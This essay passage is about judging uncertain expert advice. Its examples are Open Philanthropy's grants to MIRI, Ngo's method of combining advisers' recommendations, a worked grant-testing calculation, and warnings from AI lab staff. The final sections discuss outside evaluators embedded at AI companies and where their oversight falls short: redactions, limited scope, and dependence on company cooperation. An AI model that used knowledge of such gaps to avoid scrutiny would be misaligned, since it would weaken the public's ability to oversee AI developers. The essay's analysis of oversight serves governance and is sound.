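Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the third result incorrect. One reviewer wrote that he couldn't establish whether it was valid, but suspected the proof could be repaired. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. Four papers are too few to judge Soares's calibration, but most grantees give funders no forecasts.

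MIRI's explanation works better for the academics, who had little time, than for Dewey. He was still doubtful after his 100 hours, and in 2017 he put the chance that this line of research would significantly help people build safe AI at about 10%. Soares blamed some of the trouble on himself. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through the process, Soares saw that he hadn't got many of his own ideas across. An evaluator can catch such misunderstandings in the first week by explaining the grantee's view back to the grantee.

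Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most hopeful of the four advisers. That might be because the work looks better to people who understand it, or because people who already like such problems spend longer on them. Soares wrote that choosing which problems to pursue depended on "inchoate mathematical intuitions" that are very hard to pass on. He hoped these intuitions would be easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to.

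A grant of about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget was reasonable. It kept unusual research going while more evidence came in, and Open Philanthropy explained what it would want to see in two years, such as a stronger case that was easier to evaluate. But Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have defended any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The $500,000 was also partly a reward for drawing attention to the danger early and partly payment for staff time spent on the review, so other donors couldn't treat it as a judgment of the research.

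### More money and less to look at

MIRI thought the fifth result, logical induction, was the most impressive. It is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. No outsider reviewed it in 2016, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for secrecy. After the paper came out, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very favorably. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a three-year grant of $3.75 million in 2017, sooner than it had planned. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a more solid case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

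Open Philanthropy was right to respond, since this was new evidence about the work that MIRI was proudest of. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose a third of outstanding researchers would be enthusiastic about valuable work of this kind, and a tenth would be enthusiastic about work of no value. Praise from one researcher chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If a funder asks ten researchers, at least one will be enthusiastic 98% of the time when the work is valuable and 65% of the time when it isn't, so the ratio is only 1.5. Open Philanthropy had already looked for an enthusiastic researcher without success, so the ratio for its evidence is somewhere below 3.3.

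According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant also depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget from other donors. This condition is a useful check only if those donors form their own opinions.

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. He thought researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. The researchers also worried that their ideas might help others build more powerful AI, and had found they thought more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private. Soares said he aimed to tell readers what he believed, "but not necessarily why". In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack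 Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful, if only for the data it would provide on what happens when a research group stops publishing most of its work.

These may have been good reasons for MIRI, but the policy deprived donors of the kind of evidence that had led to the 2017 grant. An institute making great progress in private would have published about as much as one making none.

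Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI kept growing, from about $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) to $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would now get $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60% of its expected budget and nearly nine times the sum for 2016. Open Philanthropy said of both grants that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount.

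MIRI (2020) reported that its main secret project had "largely failed". The project was an attempt to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to make safe than the usual methods. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or his team had done the work badly.

The failure doesn't prove that the grants were mistakes, because if Dewey's 10% was right, such a bet should fail nine times in ten. The weakness was in how Open Philanthropy's decisions changed. In 2016 it had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, and two years later MIRI's work became much harder to evaluate. The committee saw material from MIRI, but other donors couldn't tell from the published reasons whether anyone qualified had examined the secret research. Open Philanthropy could have asked one or two trusted specialists to review the research in confidence and publish only their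 overall opinion. It had done part of this in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result privately.

MIRI's frankness gives a funder some reason to believe its next assessment of its own work, because nobody outside MIRI could have contradicted a more cheerful report. But MIRI (2024) now concentrates on informing policymakers and the public, because it thinks an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend the most advanced AI research. A donor considering it today has to judge that claim and MIRI's skill at persuading people, and its record in mathematics has little bearing on either.

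### Combining advice instead of probabilities

For the later grants, each committee member decided how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations, and each organization received the average of the members' figures, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. The members therefore didn't have to agree on how likely MIRI was to succeed, or on anything else except the budget.

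Richard Ngo has defended a general version of this idea. He thinks that when advisers' views of the world are too different to merge, we should let each adviser work out what to do and then combine their recommendations. The usual alternative, averaging their probabilities and deciding from those, can go badly wrong.

In his example, a student wonders whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she would very likely get in and very likely regret going. The other thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this.

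| | Chance of getting in | Chance of being happy there | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second adviser | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Averaged probabilities | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the application is worth the effort only when the chance of both is above 15%, each adviser would tell her not to apply. If she averaged their probabilities, she would apply, even though neither adviser thinks the chance is that high.

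She could avoid this by averaging only the last column, which gives 9%. Ngo accepts that, but thinks it often won't work for larger questions, because advisers may value different things or measure success in different units. An adviser who believes the whole future is at stake will produce numbers so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Giving each adviser control of a share of the budget prevents this. The shares should depend on how useful each adviser's advice has been. Ngo adds that an overconfident adviser may still rank the options correctly, so poor calibration should reduce her influence less than it would if we used her probabilities directly.

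There are several objections, some of which Ngo raises himself. Some choices allow no compromise. If one adviser wants a bridge upstream and another wants it downstream, giving each half the money would leave two unfinished bridges. Ngo replies that real decisions usually offer more than two options. Advice is also harder to score than predictions, since we seldom find out what would have happened if we had ignored it. He suggests using an adviser's predictions as a rough guide and giving the most credit to surprising ones that pointed in the right direction. Advisers who bargain over a budget may also exaggerate how much they want to give. If four committee members would give a group $1 million each and the fifth would give it $2 million, the average is $1.2 million. The fifth can raise it to $2 million by asking for $6 million.

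The method also doesn't produce new evidence. Open Philanthropy adopted it because it found it hard to judge how much to give and felt it wasn't vetting these grantees as well as it should. It warned that donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. Averaging five members' opinions helps if each has looked at something different, but it can't replace research that none of them has seen.

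### When a doubt should change the grant

The grant-maker has only the researcher to advise her, and she may not have to decide how far to trust him. After looking into the data checking, she gives the project a 10% chance of success. He tells her that, apart from the data, something about the plan looks wrong to him, though he still can't say what. She guesses that he would react this way to 30% of projects that succeed and 80% of those that fail, which lowers her estimate to 4%.

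Whether this matters depends on her break-even chance, the lowest chance of success at which the grant is worth making.

Break-even chance = cost of the grant ÷ value of success

The project costs $100,000.

| Value of success to her | Break-even chance | Decision at 10% | Decision at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 3.3% | Fund | Fund |
| $2 million | 5% | Fund | Refuse |
| $500,000 | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |

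His doubt changes the grant decision only if the break-even chance is between 4% and 10%, so she should calculate it before she spends a week investigating his intuition.

The cost should include what else the money could do. If the best alternative would use the same $100,000 to produce $150,000 worth of good, the break-even chance for a $3 million success rises from 3.3% to 5%, and his doubt is then enough reason not to fund the project. If the alternative is another project with the same goal and cost, she can compare their chances of success without putting a value on success. The donors who said that any chance of saving humanity was enough should have made the same comparison, because other groups were trying to save humanity too.

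### Refuse, fund or test

She can fund the project in stages. Suppose she values success at $2 million, and the team could spend the first $10,000 checking a sample of its data and running a small version of the main experiment. She thinks 90% of the projects that would eventually succeed would pass this test, along with 20% of those that would eventually fail. If the team passes, she pays the other $90,000.

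Of 1,000 such projects, each with a 4% chance of success, 40 would succeed and 960 would fail. The test passes 36 of the 40 and 192 of the 960. She pays for 1,000 tests and 228 full projects, about $30.5 million in all, and gets 36 successes worth $72 million. The average gain is about $41,000 per project tested.

| | Expected gain if the chance is 10% | Expected gain if the chance is 4% |
|---|---|---|
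| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Fund fully | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| Test first | $146,000 | $41,000 |

The test is the best choice for any starting chance between about 1.6% and 27%, which includes both 10% and 4%. She therefore no longer needs to know whether the researcher's doubt deserves a likelihood ratio of 0.2 or 0.8. She will learn more from the test result than she could from his intuition, and she can also make the offer by Friday.

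The numbers are guesses, and testing has an advantage only if the test can tell good projects from bad. If half of all projects would pass regardless of their prospects, testing would be worse than refusing at 4% and worse than funding fully at 10%. MIRI had warned that Open Philanthropy's review would be almost that uninformative. Before the test, a grant-maker should ask applicants what result they expect and what they would conclude from a bad one. If they say a bad result would mean nothing, she needs a different test.

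Some good work can't pass an early test. A team may be unable to hire anyone with six weeks of funding, and a new theory may have nothing to show for years. In these cases, a funder can give a modest grant for a year or two and write down in advance what would lead her to renew it. She should keep to those terms or explain publicly why she has changed them.

### Warnings from laboratory staff

Officials and the public face a harder version of this problem when employees of AI companies say that something is wrong. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic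 nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

An official should assess each claim in such a warning separately. Someone who works at an AI laboratory can see how its managers treat bad test results with every new model, so he is a good witness about whether the company acts responsibly. He has had no more feedback than anyone else on whether AI will cause human extinction. If he has seen an unreleased model do something alarming, that is important evidence, but the official should ask what the model did rather than adopt his estimate of the extinction risk.

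Resigning from a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere. It is weaker evidence that the person is right, because a few employees of a large company will probably leave in alarm even if it is well run. Several people from different teams who separately describe the same event are much more convincing. The 1,100 signatures are weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgments would be, because the signers read the same letter and many know each other. But the signers asked for a way to slow down if necessary, and an official can support that without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk.

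The witness may have good reasons for not saying more. Disclosing his evidence might reveal trade secrets, help people misuse a model, or break a promise of confidentiality. If he has nobody he can safely tell, his silence doesn't count for or against his warning. Governments can change this by naming someone with the technical knowledge and legal authority to hear him in private. If he won't explain himself to that person, there is some reason to discount the warning.

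In the meantime, the official can choose a response that fits how much she knows. Suppose a warning raises her estimate that a company skipped a required safety test from 5% to 15%. Asking for the test records takes little effort and may be worthwhile at either figure. A public accusation would be unfair at 15%. Shutting down a whole industry is far more disruptive than an inspection, so she needs a stronger case for it, though she doesn't need to be certain. If the harm would arrive before the inspection results, as Yudkowsky fears, she has to decide about a shutdown without them, weighing the published arguments, the losses from stopping and how likely a halt is to work.

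### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have the access an official would want. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

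These evaluators can settle many factual disputes. If a former employee says that managers ignored a failed test, evaluators can look for the result, read the messages about it and question the people involved. They can also repeat an experiment on an unreleased model, compare a company's promises with its actions, and tell the public that a warning was accurate without revealing the secret behind it. The grant-maker hoped for roughly this when she asked the researcher whether he would tell someone they both trusted.

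Evaluators can't tell us whether a much more capable model will be safe, because neither they nor the companies have one to examine. They also can't decide how much risk the public should accept. If an evaluator reports a 1% chance of a disaster, someone with the authority to act for the public has to decide whether that is too high.

Even on factual matters, his report covers only what he could examine. He may miss a decision that two managers made over lunch, or a project outside the agreed scope. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. An evaluator who expects to need the company's cooperation next year may soften a criticism without noticing. Readers should therefore look for a list of what the evaluators asked to see and didn't get. If the company has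 removed a passage, the evaluators should say whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried.
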